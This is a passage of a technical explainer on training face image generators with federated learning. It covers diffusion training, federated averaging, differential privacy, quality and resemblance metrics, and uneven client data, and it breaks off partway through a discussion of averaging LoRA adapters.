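# Training image generators on face data with federated learning and other privacy-preserving methods

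## Face images as training data, and how federated learning works

Image generators are machine-learning models that learn to produce new pictures from large collections of existing ones. Face generators train on photographs of real people. In ordinary training, one organisation gathers all the photographs on its own machines, whereas in federated learning they stay with whoever holds them. Each holder, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own images and sends an update to a server, which combines the updates into one shared model. An update may consist of gradients (the direction in which training would move each number in the model), weights (the new numbers), or an adapter (a small trainable add-on to a model that otherwise stays fixed).

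The updates and the finished model both depend on the training photographs, so they can reveal information about the faces even when the photographs themselves are never shared. Most experiments on this problem use CelebA, a public dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photographs.

### Who holds face images

Phones hold many face images, clinics hold portraits of patients, and companies that check identity by face hold selfies and passport scans. The Google paper that introduced federated learning, *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), gave photos taken on phones as an example of data that is useful for training but too private to collect.

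A leaked face image is harder to remedy than a leaked password because people cannot replace their faces. In the opening findings of the *Biometric Information Privacy Act*, the Illinois General Assembly noted that social security numbers can be changed after a compromise, whereas biometrics are biologically unique. Anyone who obtains a recognisable image can also compare it with other photographs of the same person, even years later.

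Hospitals might still want to train together on such images to diagnose rare genetic disorders. Some of these disorders alter the face in characteristic ways, and a diagnostic tool called GestaltMatcher compares a patient's photograph with those of patients already diagnosed. A single hospital sees few cases of any one disorder, and privacy law often stops hospitals from sending patient photographs to a central database. Ünal, Baykara and colleagues therefore trained GestaltMatcher's network by federated learning in *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* (2025). The federated version kept over 90% of the performance of central training. With eight hospitals, it ranked the right syndrome first for 50.2% of test photographs of the better-documented syndromes, and for 48.1% when no two hospitals had a syndrome in common.

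However, Ünal and colleagues simulated the hospitals by dividing one existing database into 4, 8 or 16 parts. Their network also recognises faces rather than generating them, so the result provides little evidence about how well a federated generator would produce faces or how much of a patient's appearance it would reveal.

### How a diffusion model trains on a photograph

The generators in this literature are mostly diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version that federated experiments commonly adapt. Training starts from a photograph x₀ and mixes it with random noise:

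xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · noise

As the step number t runs from 1 to 1,000, aₜ shrinks from almost 1 to almost 0. On the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, the photograph has a weight of about 0.28 at step 500, against 0.96 for the noise. At step 1,000 the photograph's weight is about 0.006, and nothing of the face is visible.

For each training example the computer picks a photograph, a random step and a fresh sample of noise, and makes the mixture. The network f receives the mixture and the step number and predicts the noise. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over photographs, steps and noise samples:

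loss = average of ‖noise − f(xₜ, t)‖²

To generate a picture, the computer starts from pure noise and applies the network 1,000 times. Each time, it subtracts a little of the predicted noise, and at every step except the last it adds some fresh random noise. In a federated system, each client computes the loss on its own photographs. The resulting gradient contains some information about the original photograph, x₀, partly obscured by a randomly chosen timestep and random noise that the client does not share.

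Running diffusion on every pixel takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the process into a compressed space. An encoder first shrinks the image (for example, from 512 × 512 pixels to a 64 × 64 grid), the diffusion model adds and removes noise there, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. They also added text captions, which a language network converts into a set of vectors. Layers called cross-attention then let each part of the image draw on the words most relevant to it. The loss has the same form, except that f now receives the compressed noisy image, the step and the caption. Developers can train the encoder and decoder once and reuse them for many diffusion models.

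### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues called their algorithm federated averaging, or FedAvg. Suppose that clinic A holds 300 face photographs and clinic B holds 100, and follow a single weight among the model's millions, which now stands at 0.40. The server sends the current model to both clinics. Each trains it for a while on its own photographs. At clinic A the weight rises to 0.48, at clinic B it falls to 0.24, and both clinics send their new weights back. The server averages them in proportion to the number of photographs:

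(300/400) × 0.48 + (100/400) × 0.24 = 0.42

The server does the same for every other weight, then sends out the new model, and the next round begins. With K clients, the new weight is the sum of (nₖ/n) · wₖ, where nₖ is the number of images at client k, n is the total number of images, and wₖ is client k's value for the weight. A plain average of the two clinics' values would have been 0.36, so weighting by image count determines whether the weight goes up or down in this example. In this basic form, the server receives 0.48 and 0.24 separately and can link each value to the clinic that sent it.

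Averaging two neural networks does not always give a usable one. McMahan and colleagues tested this with models that read handwritten digits. Averaging two models that began from different random weights produced a bad model, while averaging two that began from the same weights produced a model better than either. FedAvg starts all clients from the same weights in every round. Clients send less data if they train for longer between rounds. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with a method that sends a gradient after every step. But longer training also lets the clients' models drift apart between rounds. When Ünal and colleagues averaged their eight hospitals' models only once, after 50 passes over the data, the share of correct first guesses fell from 50.2% to 37.4%.

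The algorithm carries over to image generators with little change. In *Training Diffusion Models with Federated Learning*, de Goede, Cox and Decouchant (2024) had each client minimise the noise-prediction loss during local training and kept the averaging step unchanged. The main difficulty is uneven data (called non-IID data in the technical literature), where no client's images represent the whole. Weighting by dataset size accounts for clients holding different numbers of images, but it helps much less when the images differ in kind, because each client then pulls the model towards whatever is most common in its own images, such as one family's faces on a phone.

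Federated systems also differ greatly in scale. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "cross-silo" training among a few institutions from "cross-device" training across many phones and gives typical figures for each.

| | Institutions | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | 2–100 | up to 10 billion |
| Availability | almost always online | a fraction at any time, often varying with the hour |
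| Participation | the same clients can return every round | 50–5,000 phones per round, each usually taking part once |
| Dropouts | few | 5% or more of each round |
| Main bottleneck | computing or communication | usually communication |

Image generators are large, which favours institutions as clients. De Goede and colleagues assumed a small number of clients with reasonable computing power and large datasets. *Federated training performs as well as centralized for 3D Latent Diffusion* (2026) describes a case like this with brain scans instead of faces. Five sites trained one generator, sharing only model parameters and, once, three summary statistics per site. The federated model's images showed the intended diagnosis as reliably as those from a centrally trained model and were closer to real scans, but they were somewhat less varied. A plausible cause is that averaging pulls the model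 towards anatomy common to all sites. If the same happened with faces, the generator would probably lose unusual ones first.

### Where information can escape, and who can see it

Information about a face can leave a client through the update, the finished model and the images it generates. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that an update can never contain more information than the training data and will generally contain much less. This is little reassurance for photographs, because a small fraction of the information in a portrait is enough to identify someone. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) warns against assuming that the updates or the resulting model are anonymous. It also notes that reconstructing training data from updates is complicated and works only for a fraction of the data, so it recommends assessing each case individually.

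The finished model is a separate risk because it persists after the updates are gone and may go to people who had no part in the training. The images it generates spread further, so someone who has never had access to the model can recognise a neighbour in one.

What an observer can learn depends on what they have access to. In basic federated averaging, the server's operator sees every client's update. The usual assumption is that the server is honest-but-curious, meaning that it follows the protocol but its operator studies whatever it receives. A malicious operator could also tamper with the training. Other clients do not see each other's updates, but they receive the shared model in each round they join and can compare successive versions. The UK Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) lists such changes over time,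 along with gradients and a single client's update, among the things an attacker might observe. Engineers may see several versions of the model from different training runs. Users of the released model may only be able to request images, or they may have the weights, which allows much closer inspection. A protection against one of these observers may not work against another. For example, encrypting updates on their way to the server does not change what the released model reveals.

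### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a released result can depend on any one contribution to the data. Let A be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks a single contribution. The procedure satisfies differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

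The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If δ is negligible and ε is 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7, so a result that had a 10% chance of occurring without someone's photograph has at most a 27% chance with it. An observer who sees the result can therefore infer only a limited amount about whether the photograph was in the training data. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.1, which is strong protection. At ε = 10 it is about 22,000, and the inequality by itself guarantees very little protection.

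The guarantee also depends on what counts as one contribution, so an epsilon is hard to interpret without its unit. The guarantee may cover a single record, here one photograph, or everything a client holds, which Avent and colleagues call user-level privacy. User-level privacy is stronger, since protecting each selfie separately does little for someone with 200 selfies on a phone. In a hospital network, the client is a whole hospital, but the unit that matters to a patient is all the photographs of that patient, which neither standard definition describes.

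### Measuring image quality and resemblance

The standard score for image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A ready-made image classifier converts every real and every generated image into a list of features. The score compares the mean m and the covariance C of the features in the two sets:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

A lower FID is better, and two sets with the same mean and covariance score zero. Because FID compares whole sets, it cannot show whether any one generated face belongs to a real person. Researchers usually compute it against the training images, so a generator that reproduced its training photographs would get a nearly perfect score. Ho and colleagues reported an FID of 3.17 against the training images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures of objects and animals, and 5.24 against test images that the model had not seen. The score can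 therefore change substantially with the choice of reference images, but the gap does not prove copying, because the test set is also smaller and FID tends to rise with smaller sets.

Resemblance to a particular person needs a face-recognition model. Such a model turns each face into a vector p or q, and a common comparison is the cosine distance that Ünal and colleagues also use:

distance = 1 − (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

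Two faces match if the distance falls below a threshold. *IDDM* (2026), a study of generators personalised to one individual, sets the threshold so that only 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people would match by mistake, and counts how many images match the real person. It repeats the test with seven recognition models because their results sometimes differ. It scores only images in which a detector finds a face, which can leave out badly distorted portraits. The match rate therefore has to be read alongside the share of images with a detectable face.

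Even a strict threshold can produce false matches in a large search. If an auditor compares one generated face with 10,000 people in a training set, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 yields about one false match on average. Such a match is weak evidence of identity leakage until the auditor also compares the face with people outside the training set to see how many matches occur by chance. The vectors also need protection, because Ünal and colleagues trained a network to rebuild patients' faces from them, and some of the results closely resembled the originals.

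Most of these measurements use faces from CelebA and related datasets. CelebA-HQ is a higher-quality version with 30,000 images. Experiments often use only a small part of it. For example, *Location Matters* (2026), a study of how to protect photographs from personalised generators, takes 50 people from each of its datasets and protects four images of each person. Federated experiments usually divide such a dataset among simulated clients. Celebrity portraits are mostly well lit and posed, unlike clinical photographs or phone snapshots. They are also widespread online, so a pretrained text-to-image model may already have been trained on pictures of the same people before federated training begins. A recognisable celebrity in its output therefore need not have come from any client's photographs.

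## Training a whole diffusion model across separate face collections

The most direct way to build a face generator from separate collections is to train all the weights of a diffusion model with federated averaging. Experiments with CelebA suggest that this reduces image quality only slightly if every client holds a similar mix of faces. Quality drops further when the mixes differ, as they would between clinics or phones. The clients may also have to transfer far more data than their photographs contain.

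### Federated GANs

Researchers first tried federated image generation with generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that turns random noise into images and a discriminator that learns to tell those images from real ones. Rasouli, Sun and Rajagopal (2020), in *FedGAN*, gave every client a copy of both. After a fixed number of training steps, the clients sent both networks to a server, which averaged them, weighted by dataset size, and sent them back. Their tests used five clients and included CelebA. They proved that the method converges if the clients' gradients do not differ too much, though not necessarily to the model that central training would give.

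Users need only the generator to make images, so sites may not need to share the discriminator. Fan and Liu, in *Federated Generative Adversarial Learning* (2020), got the best results by synchronising both networks. The survey *Emerging Trends in Federated Learning* (2021) reports that synchronising only the generator came close with half the communication, while synchronising only the discriminator was hardly better than synchronising neither. Sharing only the generator is convenient for privacy, because the discriminator is the network that takes real photographs as input. Zhang, Qu and colleagues, in *Training Federated GANs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2021), kept each discriminator at its own site and trained one central generator against a combination of them all. They designed the combination to act like a single discriminator trained on all the data, so that the generator could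 learn from sites whose data differ greatly.

A diffusion model has only one network to train, which makes averaging simpler. *Phoenix* (Stanley Jothiraj and Mashhadi, 2023) compared a GAN with a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, dividing the pictures among ten clients so that each held at most two of the ten kinds of object. Recall, the share of the variety in the real images that the generated ones cover, was 0.1% for the GAN and 55% for the diffusion model. The diffusion model was also about six times as large, so the type of model may not explain the whole difference.

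### A training run on CelebA

De Goede and colleagues, for example, shrank CelebA's 162,770 training photographs to 64 × 64 pixels and divided them among five simulated clients, about 32,500 each. Their network had 14,892,477 weights.

The server initialized the network with random weights and sent it to all five clients. In each round, every client made five passes over its photographs, updating the weights to reduce the noise-prediction loss. It used batches of 64, which meant about 509 updates per pass. It then sent its new weights, about 60 MB at 4 bytes per weight, to the server for averaging. After 30 rounds, the server had a generator that could produce faces without the clients.

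Training took over 37 hours on one graphics card, which ran all five clients, and generating enough faces to calculate the FID took another five hours. The FID was 53. De Goede and colleagues considered the faces realistic, but they did not train the same model centrally on CelebA, so it is unclear how much of the FID is due to federation. They based their claim that federated training gives quality comparable to central training on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale pictures of clothing, 28 pixels wide.

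### Sending only part of the network

De Goede and colleagues also looked for ways to send less. The noise-predicting network is a U-Net, which has three parts. An encoder condenses the noisy image into a compact description, a bottleneck processes that description, and a decoder expands it into a noise prediction the size of the image. (This encoder and decoder belong to the diffusion network itself and are not the ones that latent diffusion uses to compress images.) Their system, FedDiffuse, can exchange the full network or save traffic in three ways:

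- USPLIT pairs up the clients at random in each round. The server still sends everyone the full network, but one client of each pair returns only the encoder and the other only the decoder, and one of them adds the bottleneck. This halves the uploads and so cuts total traffic by 25%.
- ULATDEC exchanges the bottleneck and the decoder. Each client trains its own encoder and never sends it, which saves 41%.
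- UDEC exchanges only the decoder and saves 74%.

De Goede and colleagues tested each method on Fashion-MNIST using 15 training rounds, each with five local passes. The table gives the average FID over five runs. "Uneven kinds" means each client held mostly a few types of clothing, and "uneven sizes" means some clients held far more pictures than others.

| Method | Clients | Weights sent (millions) | FID, even data | FID, uneven kinds | FID, uneven sizes |
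|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 2 | 180 | 39 | 33 | 33 |
| | 5 | 449 | 39 | 43 | 23 |
| | 10 | 899 | 61 | 64 | 76 |
| USPLIT | 2 | 135 | 37 | 38 | 55 |
| | 5 | 344 | 41 | 61 | 39 |
| | 10 | 674 | 62 | 70 | 87 |
| ULATDEC | 2 | 106 | 45 | 49 | 54 |
| | 5 | 264 | 53 | 72 | 122 |
| | 10 | 528 | 70 | 101 | 137 |
| UDEC | 2 | 48 | 49 | 49 | 78 |
| | 5 | 119 | 51 | 75 | 139 |
| | 10 | 238 | 72 | 98 | 147 |

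Central training scored an FID of 43, and de Goede and colleagues judged by eye that images were acceptable up to 72. When the data was split evenly among clients, USPLIT did as well as sending the full network. ULATDEC and UDEC did worse, and they leave each client with a different generator that is only partly shared. With five clients and an even split, the clients' UDEC generators scored from 35 to 71. Under both methods the server never holds a complete model, so neither suits a project that wants to release one. The full network did much better with five clients of uneven size (23) than with five equal ones (39), and de Goede and colleagues could not explain why.

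The comparison with central training is also less favourable than it looks, because De Goede and colleagues reached parity by using five times as much computation. Their federated clients made 75 passes over the data, whereas the central model made 15. When the clients made only one pass per round, and so trained as long as the central model, quality soon fell below the acceptable level as the number of clients grew.

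Tun, Thwal and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning with Diffusion Models for Privacy-Sensitive Vision Tasks*, gave both sides the same amount of training, 1,500 passes. On Fashion-MNIST, the central model scored 7.93 and the federated one, with ten moderately uneven clients, 17.03. Making the clients' data more alike improved the federated score only to 15.58. They found the federated pictures somewhat blurry but otherwise comparable to the eye. On a small medical dataset of 2,482 lung scans the gap was much wider, 48.17 against 134.98. (These scores are far lower than those of de Goede and colleagues partly because the two groups trained for different lengths of time and computed FID from different numbers of images. Only comparisons within a study are safe.)

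### Federated and central training on the same faces

Two later studies did train a central model on CelebA for comparison, both at 64 × 64 pixels. *FedDM* (Vora, Bouacida and colleagues, 2024) used ten clients, six of which took part in each round. After 20 rounds of ten local passes, the federated model had an FID of 6.94, compared with 6.73 for the central one. *FedPhD* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 20 clients and a network of 35.7 million weights. With data distributed evenly across clients, federated averaging had an FID of 6.42, compared with 5.86 for central training. Part of that gap may not be due to federation, because *FedPhD* smoothed the central model's weights over time, a standard way to improve diffusion models, but did not smooth the federated ones.

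The difference of 0.21 that Vora and colleagues found is too small to tell us much, because they report an FID of 7.24 in one table and 6.16 in another for what appears to be the same experiment on CIFAR-10. Still, it seems fair to conclude from both studies that federated training lowers image quality only slightly on small celebrity portraits when each client's faces resemble everyone else's. The loss may be greater for larger images. When Vora and colleagues trained a latent diffusion model on photographs of churches at 256 × 256 pixels, the best federated score was 11.79, against 9.07 for central training. Neither study checked whether the generated faces matched people in the training set, which a low FID cannot rule out.

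### How much data the clients transfer

In each round, every participating client receives the network once and sends it back once. The total number of weights transferred is therefore

traffic = 2 × rounds × clients per round × weights in the network

For the CelebA run of de Goede and colleagues, this gives 2 × 30 × 5 × 14,892,477, or about 4.47 billion numbers, which take up 17.9 GB at 4 bytes each. The training photographs take up 162,770 × 64 × 64 × 3 bytes, or 2.0 GB, at one byte for each of three colours per pixel. The clients therefore transferred about nine times as much data as they would have by uploading their uncompressed photographs, and compressed files would be smaller still.

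Longer training increases the amount of data a client transfers relative to the size of its own photo collection. Long and colleagues ran federated averaging on CelebA for 1,000 rounds in one set of experiments and 5,000 in another. A client that joined every round would transfer 286 GB in the shorter runs and about 1.4 TB in the longer ones, although its share of the photographs was only about 0.1 GB.

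Text-to-image models are much larger. Stanley Jothiraj and Mashhadi noted in 2023 that large diffusion models have over a billion weights. With one billion weights, the same 30 rounds with five clients would transfer 1.2 TB in total, or 240 GB per client. With ten billion, the total would be 12 TB. Even at 512 × 512 pixels, the uncompressed CelebA training set would take up 128 GB, about a tenth of the traffic for the one-billion-weight model. Federated training of a whole image generator therefore rarely saves bandwidth, so it has to be justified by keeping the photographs in place. The size of these transfers is also a strong reason to freeze a ready-made model and send only small updates.

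Clients can send the whole network with less traffic by storing each weight less precisely. Vora and colleagues rounded weights from 32 bits to 8, which should cut each transfer to a quarter of its size. Before sending its weights, each client generated some sample images and used them to choose the rounding scale. On CIFAR-10 the FID rose only from 6.16 to 7.06, whereas rounding to 16 bits without this calibration gave 10.24. Their table of data volumes shows a saving of only half, but the 32-bit figure is probably wrong, because it is the same as the 16-bit figure for the same number of rounds.

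Another way is to make the network smaller. Long and colleagues removed 44% of the weights, which cut the computation per image by about the same proportion, and their method's FID on CelebA rose only from 7.31 to 7.48. Removing 74% raised the FID to 13.44. Computing power matters as much as bandwidth for most clients. Training a 35-million-weight model with ten simulated clients took Stanley Jothiraj and Mashhadi about 11 hours per round. Tun and colleagues considered such training feasible only for institutions with enough computing power, though they thought it might become possible on phones in future.

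### Why uneven data hurts

Uneven data would do no harm if the clients averaged often enough. If every client computes the gradient over all its photographs, takes one step and sends the result, the weighted average of those steps is the step that central training would take on the pooled photographs. Uneven data does harm when clients take more than one step before averaging, because each client starts its second step from weights already adapted to its own faces and moves further in that direction.

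The effect on a diffusion model can be worked out from its training objective. The best possible noise prediction for a noisy image x at step t, when the photographs come from several clients, is

f(x, t) = p₁(x, t) · f₁(x, t) + p₂(x, t) · f₂(x, t) + …

Here fₖ is the best prediction for client k's photographs alone, and pₖ is the probability that x came from client k. Suppose clinic A holds 300 photographs of children and clinic B holds 100 photographs of adults. If x is almost pure noise, it could have come from either clinic, and the probabilities are close to 3/4 and 1/4. Once a child's face is visible in x, the probability for clinic A rises to nearly 1, and clinic B's prediction should hardly count. Federated averaging uses the proportions 3/4 and 1/4 for every image. It also averages the models' weights rather than their predictions, which gives a similar result only while the clients'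 models are close together. A single network can in principle learn the right combination, but long local training keeps moving the clients' models away from it.

Few identities per client make this worse. In the extreme case of a client with a single photograph x₀, the mixing formula for diffusion training can be solved for the noise:

noise = (xₜ − √aₜ · x₀) / √(1 − aₜ)

A network that has stored x₀ can therefore predict the noise perfectly, and local training pushes it towards doing so. Training on a phone with a few dozen photographs of one family has the same effect, but more weakly. Averaging then combines many networks that have each begun to memorise different people. Such training is also likely to leave more information about those people in each update, which could help someone reconstruct their faces from it.

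None of the experiments described here divided CelebA by person. Long and colleagues came closest, giving each client only young men, old men, young women or old women. The FID of federated averaging rose from 6.42 to 14.89 when clients made five local passes between averages. Averaging after every pass, with the same total training, gave an FID of 9.55 but required five times the traffic. This fits the explanation above. Real collections could be far more uneven, since each of these clients still held thousands of different photographs from a quarter of the dataset.

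Tun and colleagues seemed to find the opposite about local training. On CIFAR-10, the FID fell from 79.79 with one local pass per round to 18.22 with ten, but both runs lasted 300 rounds, so the clients with ten passes trained ten times as much. Their experiment on the number of clients has a similar problem. Spreading the same pictures over 50 clients instead of ten raised the FID from 21.42 to 48.69, but only ten clients took part in each round, so the larger group also trained on about a fifth as much data. The effect of uneven data is easier to interpret, and smaller. Going from nearly even to very uneven data raised the FID from 20.57 to 25.40. The differences between clients were also visible in the pictures. After 300 rounds, one client's newly trained local model still produced pictures with a bluish tinge that were rare among the other clients' pictures.

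### Remedies for uneven data

Long and colleagues tested several remedies on their divided CelebA data, with the same total number of local passes for each.

| Method | What it changes | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | nothing | 14.89 |
| FedProx | penalises a client's weights for moving away from the shared model | 16.33 |
| SCAFFOLD | corrects each local step by an estimate of the client's drift | 32.32 |
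| MOON | uses an extra training objective that compares the local and shared models' internal features | 12.56 |
| FedDiffuse | exchanges only part of the network | 17.42 |
| FedPhD, with 44% of weights removed | averages more often, in groups with a balanced mix of faces | 7.48 |

FedPhD, their own method, adds a layer of intermediate servers close to the clients. These servers average their clients' models after every local pass, and the central server combines the results every five rounds. Clients are more likely to join an intermediate server if their photos make its mix of faces more even, so a server with many photos of old men tends to attract clients with photos of young women. Long and colleagues report up to 88% less communication than with federated averaging after every pass. The reduction is smaller, at 40%, when compared with averaging every five passes. Their measure also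 gives less weight to data that travel a short distance, so these percentages are not reductions in bytes sent.

Finding a balanced group requires each client to disclose how many of its photographs belong to each category. Counts for four broad categories reveal little, but counts by family or ethnic group would be sensitive. Long and colleagues suggested adding noise to the counts or combining them cryptographically, but did neither.

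Vora and colleagues chose the approach of FedProx. To the noise-prediction loss, each client adds the term

(μ/2) · ‖w − w₀‖²

where w stands for its current weights, w₀ for the weights it received at the start of the round, and μ for the strength of the pull back towards them. They report considerably better images on uneven data, but only in a graph, and the accompanying text says that it shows CIFAR-10 while the caption says CelebA. Other results are less encouraging. FedProx was worse than plain averaging on faces in the table above, and Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Diffusion Models*, found it worse in all six of their settings on CIFAR-100 and in three of six on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that the penalty shortens a client's steps without correcting their direction. SCAFFOLD is no more predictable. It did very badly on faces but was better than plain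 averaging in all six of the CIFAR-10 settings.

Stanley Jothiraj and Mashhadi instead let clients share some real images. Their method, Phoenix, first trains a starting model on a small common pool of pictures, and each client then adds the pool to its own data. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and at most two kinds of object per client. With a pool of 2,000 pictures, or 4% of the training set, precision (the share of generated images that look realistic) rose from 33% to 82%, and recall rose from 55% to 62%. With 10,000 pictures, precision was 83% and recall 70%. Their FID scores are harder to use because most are below 1, and ordinary federated training on even data scores better than central training (0.11 against 0.78).

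Such a pool is harmless when the images show objects or animals, but with faces it would mean copying some people's photographs to every client, which federated training is supposed to avoid. The pool could use public portraits or volunteers' photographs, but these would help less if they did not resemble the clients' own faces, and these experiments did not test that.

Phoenix also has a version without a pool, in which each client keeps the last block of the decoder local and the server disconnects clients whose generated images have low precision in two consecutive rounds. Precision rose to 59% and recall to 76%, but the FID was slightly worse than without these measures. In a face system, the server might disconnect clients whose photographs are unusual, such as a clinic that treats rare disorders.

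Peng and colleagues avoided sharing real images by generating substitutes. In their method, FedDDPM, each client first trains a diffusion model on its own data and sends the model to the server. The server uses each model to generate a tenth as many images as that client's dataset contains, then combines them into an auxiliary set that roughly reflects the clients' combined data. Federated training then proceeds as usual, except that after each averaging step the server trains the shared model further on the auxiliary set.

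They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 15 of which took part in each round. When each client held only a few kinds of object, the FID fell from 39.3 with plain averaging to 22.3. A version that makes the correction only once, when progress slows, scored 21.5 and stopped after 280 rounds instead of 600. Federated training was still necessary. In a separate test with a different uneven split, a model trained only on generated images scored 47.3, against 35.3 for plain averaging and 21.7 for FedDDPM.

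FedDDPM requires clients to trust the server. In the CIFAR-10 test, each client trained its model on about 500 pictures for 400 passes before sending it. If these had been photographs of a few people, the server would have received a generator trained to reproduce their appearance and used it to make images of them, which an honest-but-curious operator could look at. Peng and colleagues did not test the method on faces.

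Both groups also offer proofs that their training converges. Peng and colleagues derive the usual rate for this kind of algorithm, in which the average squared size of the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. Their proof assumes that the auxiliary images have the same distribution as the real ones, which is doubtful for clients with few photographs. The proof by Vora and colleagues has a gap because they conclude that the error goes to zero even though their bound on it includes a random-noise term that does not shrink during training.

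### Recent results and real users' faces

The strongest recent evidence for federated training is a November 2026 brain-scan study, *Federated training performs as well as centralized for 3D Latent Diffusion*. Unlike de Goede and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST comparison, it trained both models equally, with 2,000 rounds of one local pass for the federated model and 2,000 passes for the central one. The data came from 4,028 people, and the five sites differed naturally, for example in the phase of the research project or the make of scanner. A classifier trained on real scans to tell healthy people from Alzheimer's patients had an AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) of 0.934 on the federated model's images, 0.922 on the central model's images and 0.920 on real scans.

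The federated images had a 38% lower FID than the central ones, possibly because they were less varied. The average similarity between pairs of scans of healthy people was 0.918 for the federated images, 0.905 for the central ones and 0.896 for real scans. For both models, 90% to 95% of the FID came from the distance between the average features of real and generated scans, and the rest came from differences in spread. A generator that produces mostly typical brains can therefore score well. A similar loss of variety in generated faces would be easy to miss in FID.

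The study provides no direct evidence about faces, because the researchers removed the skull and surrounding tissue from every scan before training. Training also took 20,000 transfers of the diffusion network over 2,000 rounds with five sites, compared with 300 transfers in the CelebA run by de Goede and colleagues.

Other researchers do not average weights at all. *Regime-Aware Router Learning for Multi-Domain Medical Image Generation with Diffusion Experts* (2026) describes an approach called Decentralized Diffusion Models, in which a separate "expert" model trains on each part of the data. A small additional network, the router, determines how to combine the experts' noise predictions. This closely follows the formula above for the best prediction, with the router estimating the probabilities pₖ. Training the experts separately avoids the conflict between clients. But if each part were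 one client's collection, anyone holding that client's expert would have a generator trained only on that client's faces, without the blending that averaging provides.

None of these studies trained a generator on faces held by real users. The CelebA experiments simulated clients by dividing one public dataset, and the brain-scan study ran its five sites on a research testbed with scans from two existing archives. A company could have trained a face generator across its users' phones without publishing the results, but published research has not yet shown how well this works with ordinary people's photographs.

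## Fine-tuning a ready-made text-to-image model with small updates

Few clients have the photographs or computing power to train an image generator from scratch, even for faces as small as those in the CelebA experiments. Ready-made text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion can already generate much larger faces, so a client need only add what the model lacks, such as one person's appearance or the facial signs of a rare disorder. A few photographs can be enough, and the update can be small because most or all of the model stays fixed.

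### Textual inversion, DreamBooth and LoRA

A text-to-image model begins by looking up each word of the prompt in a table of vectors. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced textual inversion, which adds one new vector to the table and leaves the rest of the model alone. The user chooses a placeholder word S and provides three to five photographs. The vector for S starts as a copy of the vector for a rough description, such as "cat". Training pairs the photographs with prompts such as "a photo of S" and adjusts only this vector to reduce the usual diffusion loss:

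v* = the vector v that minimises the average of ‖noise − f(xₜ, t, prompt containing v)‖²

Gal and colleagues used a model with 1.4 billion weights and kept them all fixed. After 5,000 training steps, the user can write "an oil painting of S", where S stands for the subject, and get one.

DreamBooth changes the whole network instead. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, paired three to five photographs with a prompt such as "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare word with little meaning of its own. Training on so few pictures can make every dog that the model draws resemble this one. To prevent this, the model first generates about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs, and training continues on those as well:

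loss = loss on the subject's photographs + λ · loss on the generated pictures

Ruiz and colleagues set λ to 1. Training took about five minutes on one data-centre graphics card.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a compromise between changing one vector and changing everything. *LoRA* (2021) introduced it for language models. The original weights W₀ of a layer stay fixed, and training adds the product of two thin matrices:

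W = W₀ + B · A

If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B might have 1,000 rows and 4 columns, and A would then have 4 rows and 1,000 columns. The shared dimension, here 4, is the rank. The client then trains and sends 8,000 numbers for this layer instead of a million. Users often combine LoRA with DreamBooth by training the adapter on DreamBooth's prompts.

*HyperDreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives sizes for Stable Diffusion. It shrinks the adapter further by splitting A and B into a fixed random part and a small trained part. For textual inversion, the table uses the vector length of 512 reported in *RELIC* (Chen, Su and Li, 2024), a federated version of the method.

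| Method | What stays fixed | What the client trains and sends | Size of one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | the whole model | one word vector | 2 KB |
| Lightweight DreamBooth | original weights and random matrices | about 30,000 numbers | 120 KB |
| LoRA, rank 1 | original weights | about 386,000 numbers | 1.6 MB |
| DreamBooth | image encoder and decoder | noise-predicting network and text encoder | over 1 GB |

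Exchanging a whole model of one billion weights with five clients over thirty rounds would transfer 1.2 TB, compared with only about 0.5 GB for the rank-1 adapter and 0.6 MB for the word vector. The smaller updates reduce computation much less than data transfer, because each client still has to run the full model on every training step. Textual inversion, which learns only the word vector, transfers the least data, but Ruiz and colleagues found it five times slower than DreamBooth.

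A small update can still describe a face well. In the original DreamBooth study, which used objects and pets, 68% of judgements favoured DreamBooth for likeness and 22% favoured textual inversion. On faces, however, the HyperDreamBooth study found almost no difference in likeness as measured by face recognition (0.618 for DreamBooth, 0.623 for textual inversion), although DreamBooth did better on general image similarity. A plausible reason is that the model has already learned how human faces vary, so textual inversion's single vector can pick out a particular face, whereas an unusual teapot requires details that the model has never learned.

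### Why averaging adapters is not straightforward

Federated averaging works on word vectors and whole networks without modification, at least mathematically. A LoRA adapter is harder to average because its effect on the model is a product. The server should compute the average of the clients' products, but the simplest implementation averages the B matrices and the A matrices separately. For two clients with shares p₁ and p₂ of the photographs, multiplying these averages gives

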